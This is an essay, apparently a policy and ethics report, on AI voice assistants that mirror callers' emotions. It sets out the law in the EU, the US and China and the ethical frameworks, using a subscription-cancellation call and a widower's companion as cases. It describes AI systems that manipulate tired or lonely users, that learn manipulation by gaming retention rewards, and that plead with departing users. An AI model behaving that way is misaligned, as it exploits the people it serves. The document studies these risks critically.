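A caller can know that a voice is artificial without knowing that it is copying her. In Bailenson and Yee's virtual reality experiment, *Digital chameleons* (2005), the listeners knew that the figure speaking to them was computerised, according to Jarrett (2005). The figure copied about half of the 69 participants, and eight of those, nearly a quarter, noticed.

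The delay before imitation affects how many people notice it. In the first of Hale and Hamilton's two studies, 11 of 36 people noticed when a figure copied their movements after one second, but only 1 of 26 did after three seconds. In the second study, everyone met two figures that copied them after three seconds, and 8 of 48 people noticed. If voices work similarly, a designer could make mirroring easier or harder to detect by adjusting the delay.

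Both teams excluded people who noticed the mimicry from their main analyses. This made sense for research on unnoticed mimicry, but it means that the results for persuasion and rapport can't show whether a caller who knew about the mirroring would resist it.

Imitation can also make a machine seem more human. Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008), in *Detecting digital chameleons*, gave pairs of people a simple version of the Turing test, in which each had to tell the other person from a computer. When the computer mimicked them, they did significantly worse than chance. Mirroring might therefore make an assistant's announcement that it is a machine less effective, since the caller hears the announcement once but hears the mirroring throughout the call.

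Unnoticed imitation doesn't always please people. In *Experiences of mimicry in eating disorders*, no participant noticed a confederate's mimicry, and those she copied liked her less than those she didn't. The difference is doubtful, because the reported figures narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance on a standard two-sided test. But a company can't assume that keeping quiet about mirroring will make callers like the assistant.

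A caller who hears "I adjust my voice to match yours" might discount the warmth, find the adjustment considerate, or start listening for it and feel patronised. To measure the notice's effect, a company could mirror every caller, give the notice to a random half, and compare how many in each half accept the offer.

### Telling people what the adapting is for

In the cancellation call, the caller most needs to know the purpose, because at the start only the purpose distinguishes the clarity version from the sales version. Information about purpose can strongly affect how people see a system. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* describes an experiment by Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which participants all used the same AI system but were led to believe that it had a caring motive, a manipulative motive or no particular motive. Those who thought it had a caring motive found it more trustworthy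 and empathetic.

A statement of purpose can therefore win trust that a company hasn't earned. "We adapt our voice because we care about you" would count as a disclosure of purpose, and it might make a voice adapted for sales more effective. Honest statements can also be selective. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT's "mhmm" lets them know it is following along, which is a sensible purpose, but this explanation leaves open whether the sound also makes people talk for longer.

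A better statement would give a reason that an outsider could check, by naming the measure the company used to choose the voice. That might be how often callers asked for something to be repeated, their mood at the end of the call, or how many cancelled. The company could say, "We chose this voice because fewer people cancel when they hear it," in about five seconds. If it would be embarrassed to say this, it has some reason to doubt that callers would agree.

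### Four designs for the cancellation call

If the streaming company turned mirroring off by default, the caller would hear an even voice unless she asked for an adaptive one, and nobody would be mirrored merely because they missed a line in the terms. But tired callers who would follow a slower explanation more easily might never find the setting, especially on the phone. The company could still offer the feature when it was most likely to help a sale, for instance by asking a distressed caller whether she would like a gentler voice just before presenting the half-price deal. With an end-to-end model, the company would also have to check that turning mirroring off actually stops it.

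A spoken notice reaches people who never open a settings page. "I'm an automated assistant, and I adjust my voice to yours" covers two of the three kinds of disclosure, and the company could add the third, the purpose of the adjustment. The notice would be most useful just before an offer, when the caller can still act on it and hasn't had time to forget it. But it leaves her to understand the notice at the end of a double shift, and then to discount the voice's effect without knowing how large it is.

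A visible switch deals better with changing moods and withdrawal of consent. In an app, a small light could show users and their guests when the voice is adapting, and the user could turn the adaptation off mid-sentence. On the phone, the caller could say "plain voice", much as ChatGPT users can already ask the assistant to slow down. A good switch would separate the permissions, because a caller who turns off the adaptation may reasonably assume that the company has also stopped scoring her distress. But people stop noticing lights they see every day, and a widower who finds the adaptive voice soothing has little reason to switch it off, even if it is gradually replacing his sister.

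The company could also use a neutral voice whenever the caller is buying or cancelling something. This would protect people whether or not they have understood a notice, including children and people in distress. It also fits Véliz's view that people need reminders that they are talking to a bot, since the change in voice would remind them. It would remove the softened tone from the sales version when money is at stake. The clarity version would lose little if the rule fixed only the pitch and apparent feeling, and still allowed the slower speech and longer pauses that help people follow an explanation.

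A neutral voice still has some effect. The voices in Zhang and colleagues' mock shop were persuasive without adapting to anyone, so the company would have to test its neutral voice too. The words could still flatter or agree with the caller. Rapport from earlier in the conversation might also carry over, which matters little in a five-minute cancellation but a great deal in a companion app that turns neutral only when selling the premium plan.

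The neutral voice is the best of the four for the cancellation call because it depends least on what a tired person notices, remembers or dares to refuse. The widower's evening conversations have no obvious point at which he buys something, so he would also need the switch and an honest account of the purpose.

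## What the law forbids and requires

The European Union, several American states and China have written rules that affect emotional voice assistants. These rules deal with hidden techniques that do serious harm, the data in a voice, and whether people know they are talking to a machine. They rarely address mirroring directly, and none requires a streaming company to use a neutral voice when a customer wants to cancel.

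### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act took effect in stages. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, gives February 2, 2025 as the date from which its outright bans have applied. The ban most relevant to mirroring, Article 5(1)(a), has four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
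2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explain each condition but do not bind the courts. If the company in the cancellation call uses the sales version with customers in the EU, that use alone meets the first condition.

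It probably meets the second as well. The Commission's general description of subliminal techniques includes influence whose workings the person is unaware of, although most of its examples are stimuli too brief or quiet to notice, and the caller can hear the softened voice. Krook reports a similar split among scholars. He doubts that text chatbots use subliminal techniques, since users are conscious of the exchange, but thinks that talking, moving characters might one day give cues that people take in unconsciously.

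The company would gain little by winning that argument. According to the European Commission, purposefully manipulative techniques are typically designed to exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors", such as tiredness at half past nine, and no intent to harm is required. The Commission also says that a company persuades customers when it openly analyses their emotions to serve them better, but manipulates them when it does so secretly to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The sales version resembles the second case, except that it offers a lower price.

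The third condition is harder to meet, because the distortion must be substantial. Authorities normally consider the average person in the group affected, and they need only show that the technique is likely to change decisions. If the softened voice raises retention by only three percentage points, most callers do what they would have done anyway. The company could add that anyone can cancel by asking twice. An authority could answer that, according to the Commission, people must know "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour" to make an informed decision, and the caller knows nothing about them.

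The case fails because the harm is not significant. Even a caller who forgets about the subscription when the discount ends loses only $180 over the following year. The Commission tells authorities to consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the people are and how many of them it affects. The company uses the voice on every tired caller, but thousands of small losses do not add up to significant harm, because the Commission says the effect on each individual must itself be material and significant. It also wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because the fines are so high, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

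The sales version is therefore probably legal under this article even if it is manipulative, but using the same voice to sell a ruinous loan might not be legal.

The law does not exempt emotional mirroring that a system learned rather than was designed to do. An effect on behaviour is enough, even if nobody intended it, and the Commission says that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback. A company can call such behaviour incidental only if it took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The law is stricter here than philosophers who require a manipulator to intend the influence.

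### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The authority must still show material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the law treats these people as less able to protect themselves.

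Tiredness and loneliness are not on the list. The European Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may feel it, although exploiting it could still break Article 5(1)(a). The widower who talks to an assistant every evening would therefore get this protection only if the assistant exploited something else about him, such as reduced mental capacity in old age. Serious debt could qualify the caller for protection, though working a double shift would not.

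The Commission's examples include a system that simulates human emotional responses to children, fostering unhealthy attachment and prolonging use. Another is an assistant that uses emotion recognition to support people with mental disabilities but also steers them into buying products with unrealistic promises.

Training might happen to make the softened voice work best on callers who are deeply in debt. The Commission does not automatically treat such an accidental bias as exploitation, but it may do so if the company knows that its system unlawfully discriminates against these people and that significant harm is likely, yet does nothing. A company that studies its results closely could therefore be unable to claim ignorance.

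### Harm that builds up slowly

Krook argues that the Act is unlikely to stop the harm that chatbots do over weeks, months or years, through conversations that each seem insignificant. His main case is a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking for six weeks to a chatbot called Eliza, which shares only its name with Weizenbaum's program. An authority would have to prove that the chatbot caused his death, even though he was already in despair. It would also have to show that the chatbot manipulated him purposefully, even though his death did not serve its makers' aim of getting his attention.

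Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates. He compares the Belgian case to that of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old to whom Instagram and Pinterest had recommended more than 20,000 images and videos about depression and self-harm. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, and Krook takes this as a precedent for harm by accumulation. The precedent is limited because a British inquest does not decide legal liability.

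Krook relied partly on a 2023 draft of the Act, and the European Commission's later guidelines address some of his objections. Under the guidelines, psychological harm can count even if it builds up slowly, and an authority can act before the harm happens if it is reasonably likely. One of the Commission's examples of potentially significant harm is users becoming dependent on a companion app because of its emotional cues.

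But the Commission also describes a companion that uses emotional computing to keep users more engaged, and considers significant harm unlikely as long as it does not cause unhealthy attachment or other serious effects. The widower's assistant could fit either description, and an authority might need months of evidence to tell which. The Commission also excludes changes in a person caused by outside events the company could not foresee, so a company could say that grief, not its assistant, made him stop ringing his sister. Krook seems too pessimistic about what the ban covers, but he is probably right that a case will be hard to prove.

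### Recognising emotion in a voice

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* explains that a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions. The ban does not cover tracking customers' emotions, provided that the centre doesn't track employees' emotions at the same time. The cancellation call has no employee on the line, but if the assistant passed the caller to a clerk, the company would have to make sure that the software did not infer the clerk's emotions too. A school could not use a voice tutor that infers when pupils are frustrated.

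Elsewhere, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

Which systems count as emotion recognition is disputed. The Act defines it as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Krook thought this would exclude most therapeutic chatbots, because he took biometric data to mean data that can identify a particular person. However, he was quoting a draft, and the final definition omits that requirement. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include call-centre software that infers customers' emotions from tone, pitch and volume,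 whether or not it is meant to identify them. Voice companions might also count if their makers intend them to infer emotions.

The draft also excludes pain and fatigue because they are physical states, so software that detected only the caller's tiredness would not be recognising emotion, but software that detected her distress would. Detecting a raised voice or a whisper doesn't count either, unless the system uses it to infer a feeling. A matching rule that copies a change in pitch without interpreting it therefore probably falls outside the definition.

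The law is harder to apply to an end-to-end model, which may never label an emotion, because the legal definition of emotion recognition depends on the system's purpose. A company that advertises its model as responding to users' emotional expressions would struggle to deny that the model is meant to recognise emotion. But a company that doesn't mention emotion might be able to offer a model that mirrors it without falling under the rules on emotion recognition.

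### What callers must hear

The Omnibus did not postpone the main duties to inform people. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Under Article 50(1), providers of AI systems that talk to people must design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) name voice assistants, customer support and complaints management among the systems covered. For phone calls, the Commission expects a spoken statement at the start that the caller is talking to an AI. A tone alone is not enough, nor is a line in the terms and conditions or a watermark that callers can't hear. The Commission also considers the word "assistant" too vague. The cancellation assistant calls itself "automated", which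 is clearer, though "AI" would be safer.

One notice is usually enough, but the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including complaints handling, conversations with people in distress and AI companions. Both the caller and the widower might therefore hear the notice more than once.

Article 50(3) requires a company that uses emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. The company doesn't have to disclose the purpose of the mirroring, which is the fact callers most need. "This call uses software that recognises emotion" would be enough, even if the voice then adapted to the emotion and the company had chosen that voice to reduce cancellations. A company whose mirroring involves no emotion recognition in the legal sense would only have to say that the voice is AI.

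### Data protection and unfair selling

The European Commission leaves the question of purpose to data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that records a customer's voice or attaches a distress score to her account is processing personal data. It needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that her rights do not outweigh, and it must tell her what the data is for. Stricter rules apply if it uses her voice to identify her or if the score reveals something about her health, such as depression. An ordinary annoyance score probably does not trigger these stricter rules.

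Hungary's data protection authority has applied these rules to a very similar case. In 2022 it fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €700,000 at the time, for using AI to analyse recorded customer calls for signs of emotion and decide whom to ring back. The bank had told customers that it recorded calls for quality control and complaint prevention, but not that it analysed their emotions. The authority did not need to show that anyone had suffered significant harm.

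A system that escapes the AI Act's bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Those rules may change, however, because a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports. The GDPR is also less useful against a voice assistant that mirrors a user's emotion and then discards its measurements, which still counts as processing data but leaves much less to investigate.

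The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is the best European tool against emotional mirroring used to sell. It forbids misleading and aggressive selling, along with other practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to make average consumers take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, such as staying subscribed. The European Commission notes that the directive does not require significant harm. It also cites court rulings that accurate information can mislead through its presentation, and that cognitive biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions.

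A consumer authority could therefore argue that the company disguised a sales technique as sympathy and used it on people who had called to cancel. The company would reply that the discount was real, that it asked only once and that friendly selling is normal. The directive treats burdensome obstacles to ending a contract as a sign of aggressive selling, but one polite offer is a small obstacle. The company's own trials, which show that the voice changes decisions, would make the authority's case much stronger.

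### American laws on companions, bots and voiceprints

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that give humanlike, adaptive responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is AI. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

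The law exempts bots used only for customer service, so it does not cover the cancellation call. It could well cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, since the test is what the system can do and not only how its maker describes it. Stand-alone smart speakers are also exempt, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to elicit an emotional response, so a speaker that began mirroring its owner's sadness could lose the exemption.

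California's older bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The cancellation assistant speaks by phone and announces that it is automated, so this law doesn't apply to it either.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It applies to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and every three hours in a long session. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm. This law, too, exempts customer service, and its definition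 may not cover a general assistant that never raises the user's feelings unprompted.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers, how the companies make money from engagement, and how they test for harm. The FTC issues such orders to gather information, not to accuse companies of breaking the law.

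Unlike the AI Act, the FTC's long-standing policy on unfairness recognizes that a small harm to many people can count as substantial. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult, although each customer's loss was modest. An assistant that mirrors a caller's emotion to make a sale would still be hard to challenge as unfair, because the harm must also be one that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and the caller can avoid it by repeating her request.

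Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get a person's written consent before collecting their voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. A plain recording is not a voiceprint, and it is less clear whether measurements of pitch and loudness can be. In 2022 a federal judge let a customer proceed with a claim against McDonald's over software that took drive-through orders, because the customer alleged that it had analysed features of their voice. A general-purpose assistant faces a clearer legal risk if it learns to tell members of a household apart, and possibly also if it stores a profile of each user's normal voice to make its mirroring more accurate.

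### China's draft rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on humanlike interactive AI on December 27, 2025, and took comments until January 25, 2026. The draft covered services that simulate human personality and communication and interact emotionally with users, including by voice. Any final rules may differ from the draft.

The draft went further than the Western laws in regulating emotional design. It would forbid providers to use emotional traps or manipulative algorithms to lead users into unreasonable decisions, or to set out to design products that replace human company or create dependence. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and could not obstruct users who tried to leave. The last rule would cover the companion apps that responded to departing users with pleas to stay.

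The Chinese draft would also require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene in extreme cases. European law treats emotion recognition as an intrusion that needs safeguards, whereas the draft makes it a safety duty. An assistant has to monitor a user's state to notice a crisis, but the same measurements would help a company learn when that user is easiest to persuade.

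### The regimes compared

| Rule | What it mainly regulates | Sales version of the call | The widower's evening assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Technique and harm together | Probably legal, as the harm is too small | Banned only if it manipulates him and significant harm is likely |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure | Must disclose AI and any emotion recognition | The same, probably with reminders |
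| GDPR | Data | Needs a legal basis and a stated purpose | The same, and stricter for health data |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Effect on consumers' decisions | The most promising challenge | Relevant when it sells him something |
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure and safety procedures | Exempt | Probably covered |
| New York's companion law | Disclosure and safety procedures | Exempt | Covered if it asks about feelings unprompted |
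| FTC Act | Deception and consumer injury | Possible but difficult | Depends on its claims and effects |
| Illinois's biometric law | Data | Covered if it makes a voiceprint | The same |
| China's draft | Technique, dependence and disclosure | Unclear, as the call may not count as emotional interaction | Covered |

Disclosure rules are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can call the number and listen. To enforce a rule about technique or harm, an authority needs the company's internal records. If the mirroring is learned, the authority might also have to make the company test the voice.

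## How the main ethical frameworks judge mirroring

The sales version of the cancellation call is probably legal, so a company needs more than the law to decide whether to build it. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several principles for how people should treat each other, and a designer can use each one to ask a different question about a softened voice.

### Effects on welfare

Welfare consequentialists judge an action by how well off it leaves everyone it affects, compared with the alternatives. A designer who agrees would ask whether users end up better off with mirroring than without it, counting both comfort and regret.

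The clarity version is easy to justify because callers understand more and lose nothing. The comfort version is justified in a single call, since going to bed less upset is worth an extra minute on the phone. For the widower who talks to an assistant every evening, the judgment depends on whether his relief leads him to spend less time with his sister, and research hasn't settled that. Kindness can also do harm in some settings. Akbulut and colleagues cite evidence that humanlike robots in healthcare may make people feel ashamed and reluctant to share critical information, so a patient might tell a less humanlike machine more.

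The verdict on the sales version depends on numbers the company may not have. Suppose that 3,000 of 100,000 tired callers stay because of the softened voice. Of these, 1,000 never watch anything and each waste $22.50 over three months at half price, a loss of $22,500. The other 2,000 are glad they stayed and each get enjoyment worth $12 more than they paid, a gain of $24,000. Users as a group gain a net $1,500. If those 2,000 gained only $10 each, users would lose a net $2,500.

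Few people who object to the sales version would change their minds because of $2 worth of television. A consequentialist can reply that they should, and that an objection is weak if it ignores what happens to people. But the calculation also lets one caller's enjoyment offset another's loss, and the woman who wasted $22.50 never agreed to that.

Callers hear the same voice and the same offer in the learned version as in the sales version, so if the effects are the same, a consequentialist must judge both versions the same way. The designers' intentions matter only for deciding whom to blame.

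Consequentialists also disagree about what welfare is. If it means feeling good, simulated sympathy that soothes is as good as real sympathy. Robert Nozick challenged this view in 1974 by imagining a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Many people say they would refuse to use it, which suggests that they want to have friends and not just to feel as if they do. If welfare depends on more than feelings, the comfort version still does some good, but less than the caller's mood at the end of the call suggests.

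### Respect for the caller's judgement

Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that people must never treat anyone merely as a means, but always also as an end. The word "merely" matters because people use each other all the time. The caller uses the helpline to cancel, and the company uses her to earn money. One of Kant's examples of treating someone merely as a means is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he won't. The lender can't agree to this treatment, because the trick works only if he doesn't know about it.

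A designer can apply this by asking whether the mirroring would still work if the caller understood it, and whether she could accept it. The clarity version passes, since telling her "I'm speaking slowly so that you can follow" would not make the slower speech less helpful. The comfort version probably passes too. Many people would still find a gentle voice soothing if the assistant told them it was speaking gently because they sounded exhausted. The sales version fails if callers stay only because they don't know why the voice is gentle.

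Kant assessed the principle on which a person acts, which he called a maxim. In the learned version, the company's maxim for training was roughly to reward whatever keeps callers subscribed without asking how, though nobody had a maxim about soft voices. Callers could hardly accept the company's maxim, because it would permit methods they would refuse if they knew about them.

Kantians have long struggled to decide which of an action's many true descriptions to judge. Any caller could agree to "offering a discount in a pleasant voice", but few would agree to "using her exhaustion to keep her paying". Elizabeth Anscombe objected in 1958 that Kant's test of maxims is useless without some rule for choosing the description. Here the company's own records help, because they show that the designers of the sales version chose the voice to reduce cancellations. A description that leaves this out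 doesn't explain what they did.

### Care and character

Carol Gilligan, Nel Noddings and other founders of care ethics thought that moral philosophy had paid too much attention to rules between strangers and too little to looking after people. Joan Tronto, a political theorist in this tradition, divided good care into four parts: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, meeting it competently, and paying attention to how the other person receives the help.

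A voice assistant that detects a caller's tiredness has not yet helped her. She needs an explanation of the second charge and an end to her subscription. A kind tone is a welcome addition, but it can't replace either of these. The clarity version meets her needs, and so does the comfort version if the sympathy doesn't get in the way. In the sales version, the company notices her need and uses it to delay her. The learned version detects her tiredness just as well, but nobody has taken responsibility for what follows.

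Warmth without judgement can also be dangerous. In early 2025, Bhat tested six chatbot services with ten prompts each for Bhat and Long's paper criticising simulated empathy. Character.AI and Replika sometimes gave warm, supportive answers to prompts about violent ideas that would have alarmed a person who cared about the user.

Care has a weakness as a guide for companies, because good care requires close knowledge of the person. The distress score that helps an assistant comfort someone also worries privacy lawyers. A company guided only by care could justify collecting a great deal of information about its customers, and could come to think it knows what they need better than they do.

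Virtue ethicists are more concerned with the habits a practice forms. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, and presumably they can become impatient in the same way. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) quotes a user of the companion app Replika who likes it because people, unlike a robot, come with "baggage, attitude, ego". The paper, written mostly by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, borrows the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term "frictionless" for such relationships. Someone who gets used to a voice that always matches their mood may find it harder to be patient with people whose moods differ from theirs.

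Virtue ethicists have little reason to object to the clarity or comfort versions, because a five-minute call is unlikely to form any habit in the caller. They have more reason to worry about nightly use. They can also examine the designers' habits. Designers practise insincerity when they spend their days adjusting how kind the assistant sounds to reduce cancellations, and they are careless if they never check what its training produced.

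Arguments from habit often rest on predictions nobody has confirmed. For example, people predicted that violent video games would make players violent, but attempts to show this have had little success. Frictionless conversation with an assistant might make people less patient, or it might make them calmer and easier to live with.

### Ritual without feeling

Elder (2022), in *Siri, Stereotypes, and the Mechanics of Sexism*, rejects an easy explanation of why it is wrong to shout gendered insults at a voice assistant, using the example of violent games. She turns instead to the Confucian idea of *li*, which covers the etiquette, ritual and everyday manners that shape people's lives together. In one of her cases, taken from a magazine article, a Brooklyn man called Alexa stupid when it gave him the weather in Calgary. His wife knew the device had no feelings, but the shouting made her as anxious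 as if he were shouting at a person. He eventually found that he disliked the shouting too.

Elder discusses how people speak to assistants, but the same idea applies to how assistants speak to people. A low voice after bad news can be the right form for the occasion even if the assistant feels nothing. The early Confucian philosopher Xunzi took a similar view of prayers for rain. He thought the rain would have come anyway, and that educated people valued the ceremony as a fitting form while others believed in its power. A caller might value a gentle voice in the same way, without believing that the assistant is sorry for her. The comfort version therefore does better by this standard than by one that depends entirely on sincerity.

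This argument, however, defends a fitting tone, which may not match the user's. Good manners often require people not to match each other, as when a receptionist stays calm with someone who is shouting. A designer who took ritual seriously would ask what tone suits a complaint, a bereavement or a joke, and would copy the user's tone only when it was suitable. The sales version misuses the form by using it to sell. In the learned version, training selected a tone because callers stayed, and nobody considered whether it was fitting.

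Elder also argues that designers should sometimes make assistants less "smooth" to interrupt bad habits. In 2017 a reporter found that Siri answered some sexual insults with "I'd blush if I could", which kept the conversation pleasant and left the insult unchallenged. Mirroring is also designed to be smooth, so it could leave insults unchallenged too.

The Confucian tradition only partly supports form without feeling. In the *Analects*, Confucius says he cannot bear to see people perform rituals without reverence or mourn without grief. Familiar forms can also serve a company's purposes. Elder notes that Microsoft chose a female voice because it wanted a "helpful, supportive, trustworthy assistant", and suggests that such a voice may calm people's worries about data collection without changing how the company makes money.

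### The duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars think companies should earn the trust their products invite. The law already treats lawyers, doctors and trustees as fiduciaries, who must put the interests of the people who depend on them first. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2016 that online companies holding a lot of personal information should have similar but weaker duties. At a minimum, he thought, they should not behave like con artists, who win people's trust to use it against them. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog applied the idea to product design in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They argue that a company should not design its tools, or use people's data, in ways that conflict with the best interests of those who trust it.

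A designer who accepts such a duty should ask whom the mirroring serves when the company and the user want different things. In the clarity version, they want the same thing. The comfort version is loyal if the caller welcomes the comfort and it doesn't delay her cancellation. In the sales version, the company learns from her voice that she is tired and uses that to resist her request.

The duty of loyalty also clearly applies to mirroring that an assistant learns in training, because fiduciary law doesn't depend on bad intentions. In a 1726 English case, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The court still made him hand over the lease and the profits, because it feared what trustees would do if they could gain from such situations. By the same reasoning, a company that trains an assistant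 on retention and then lets it handle cancellations has created a conflict of interest before anyone knows what the voice will do.

In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal because directors already have duties to their shareholders, and a company whose profits depend on holding people's attention can't easily be loyal to those people as well. A simpler objection is that customers don't expect shops to be loyal to them, and the caller knows that a streaming service wants her money.

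The simpler objection is weaker than it looks, because mirroring changes what a caller has reason to expect. A voice that slows down with a tired woman, repeats her complaint and sounds sorry invites her trust in a way that a flat recorded menu offering three months at half price doesn't. The designers of the sales version chose that voice because it works. A company that doesn't want a duty of loyalty can use the flat voice. Khan and Pozen's objection still stands, but it becomes a reason for companies to avoid intimate voices where they can't be loyal.

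### Appropriate relationships

Manzini and colleagues combine several of these ideas. They ask what would make a relationship between a person and an AI assistant inappropriate, and leave people free to decide what sort of relationship they want beyond that minimum. They draw four values from relationships between humans:

- Benefit, so that burdens don't consistently outweigh what the user gains.
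- Flourishing, or room for the user to grow over the long term.
- Autonomy, so that the user acts on motives of her own.
- Care, or a commitment to meeting the user's needs.

How much each value matters depends on the relationship. People tell a therapist things they would not tell a shopkeeper, and they expect different treatment. This is difficult for general-purpose assistants because their role can change within a conversation. Manzini and colleagues describe a young user who is learning to code with an AI tutor and begins to confide in it. A voice that suits one of these roles may be wrong for the other. The cancellation assistant uses a tone closer to a therapist's in a role closer to a shopkeeper's.

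The clarity version meets all four values. The comfort version also meets them for a single call, but Manzini and colleagues would want to know whether regular users become dependent. They suggest therapists' professional norms, which combine friendliness with emotional distance, as a possible model. The sales version fails on autonomy. It also fails on care, because the softened voice serves the company's need at the expense of the caller's.

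The paper is less definite about the learned version. Its first recommendation is that developers should not intentionally design assistants to create emotional dependence, and nobody intentionally designed the learned voice. But it also says that dependence can develop unintentionally, and recommends tests to detect it. It notes that developers often train on revealed preferences, such as clicks and ratings, because these are easier to measure than ideal preferences, meaning what people would want if they were well informed and had time to think. Retention is also a revealed preference, since it doesn't record why a caller stayed.

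A list of values is of limited help when the values conflict. If the widower is happier with his assistant but sees less of his family, benefit conflicts with flourishing, and the framework has no fixed way to rank them. Manzini and colleagues also acknowledge that they rely on Western traditions, which may be a poor fit for users elsewhere.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Framework | Clarity | Comfort | Sales | Learned |
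|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Good | Good for one call, uncertain over months | Depends on how many regret staying | Same as sales if the effects are the same |
| Kantian respect | Acceptable | Acceptable if she could accept it once explained | Wrong if it works only unexplained | Wrong to reward retention by any method |
| Care ethics | Good | Good if her problem is also solved | Wrong | Wrong, as nobody took responsibility |
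| Virtue ethics | Good | Harmless once, doubtful as a habit | Wrong | Careless |
| Ritual, extending Elder | Good | Good if the tone suits the occasion | Misuse of a form | Doubtful, as nobody judged the tone |
| Duty of loyalty | Good | Good if she welcomes it | Wrong | Wrong, because of the conflict of interest |
| Manzini and colleagues | Appropriate | Appropriate without dependence | Inappropriate | Unclear until tested |

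The clarity version satisfies every framework. Only the consequentialist might accept the sales version, and only if most callers are better off for staying.

The disagreement about comfort is partly about facts. If a large trial showed that soothing voices leave people calmer and that nobody becomes dependent or sees less of their friends, the worries about habits and long-term welfare would mostly disappear. Someone who thinks comfort is worth less when no one is sorry for you would not change their mind, because that is a judgement about value.

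The disagreement about the learned version is mainly about values. If the company tested its assistant after a year and found that nearly every user it kept was happy to have stayed, a consequentialist would conclude that the assistant did no harm. A Kantian or a defender of loyalty would answer that the company took a risk with other people's decisions for its own profit, and was lucky. In practice, both sides would tell a design team to test the voice before releasing it.

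### Loyalty, honesty and welfare

Loyalty to the user's own aims is the most useful framework for judging this design choice. The four versions sound alike until late in the call, so a standard based on sound can't distinguish them. They differ in whose purpose the voice serves, and loyalty is the only framework that makes this the central question. It also applies to the result the company rewards in training, which the company controls and can write down before training begins.

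The comparison is clearer if we change one feature of the sales version at a time. Suppose first that the company honestly tells callers why it chose the voice. Bhat and Long mainly object to interfaces that give people false beliefs about what a machine is, and an honest explanation avoids that. But being honest doesn't mean the company is acting in the caller's interest.

In the next case, everyone benefits. The company doesn't tell callers that the voice mirrors their emotions, and every caller who stays is later glad. Judged by welfare alone, the company has done nothing wrong. Yet it didn't know callers would be glad, and it would have used the same voice if they had all regretted staying, so it benefited them only by accident.

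If the caller had asked the company in advance to talk her out of cancelling, as in the earlier example of consent to a persuasive voice, the same soft voice and offer would seem fine. The honesty of the words and the likely effect on her welfare could be unchanged, but the assistant would now be working for her.

The best objection is that people's aims conflict, and loyalty to a person doesn't settle which aim to serve. The widower wants to talk to his assistant every evening, but he also doesn't want to become a man who talks only to a machine. An assistant that serves the first wish may defeat the second. A designer who favours the second because it is better for the widower is appealing to welfare again, even if the designer calls it loyalty. If the designer goes by what the widower would want after careful thought, someone has to guess what that is, and that person works for a company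 that earns more when the widower keeps talking.

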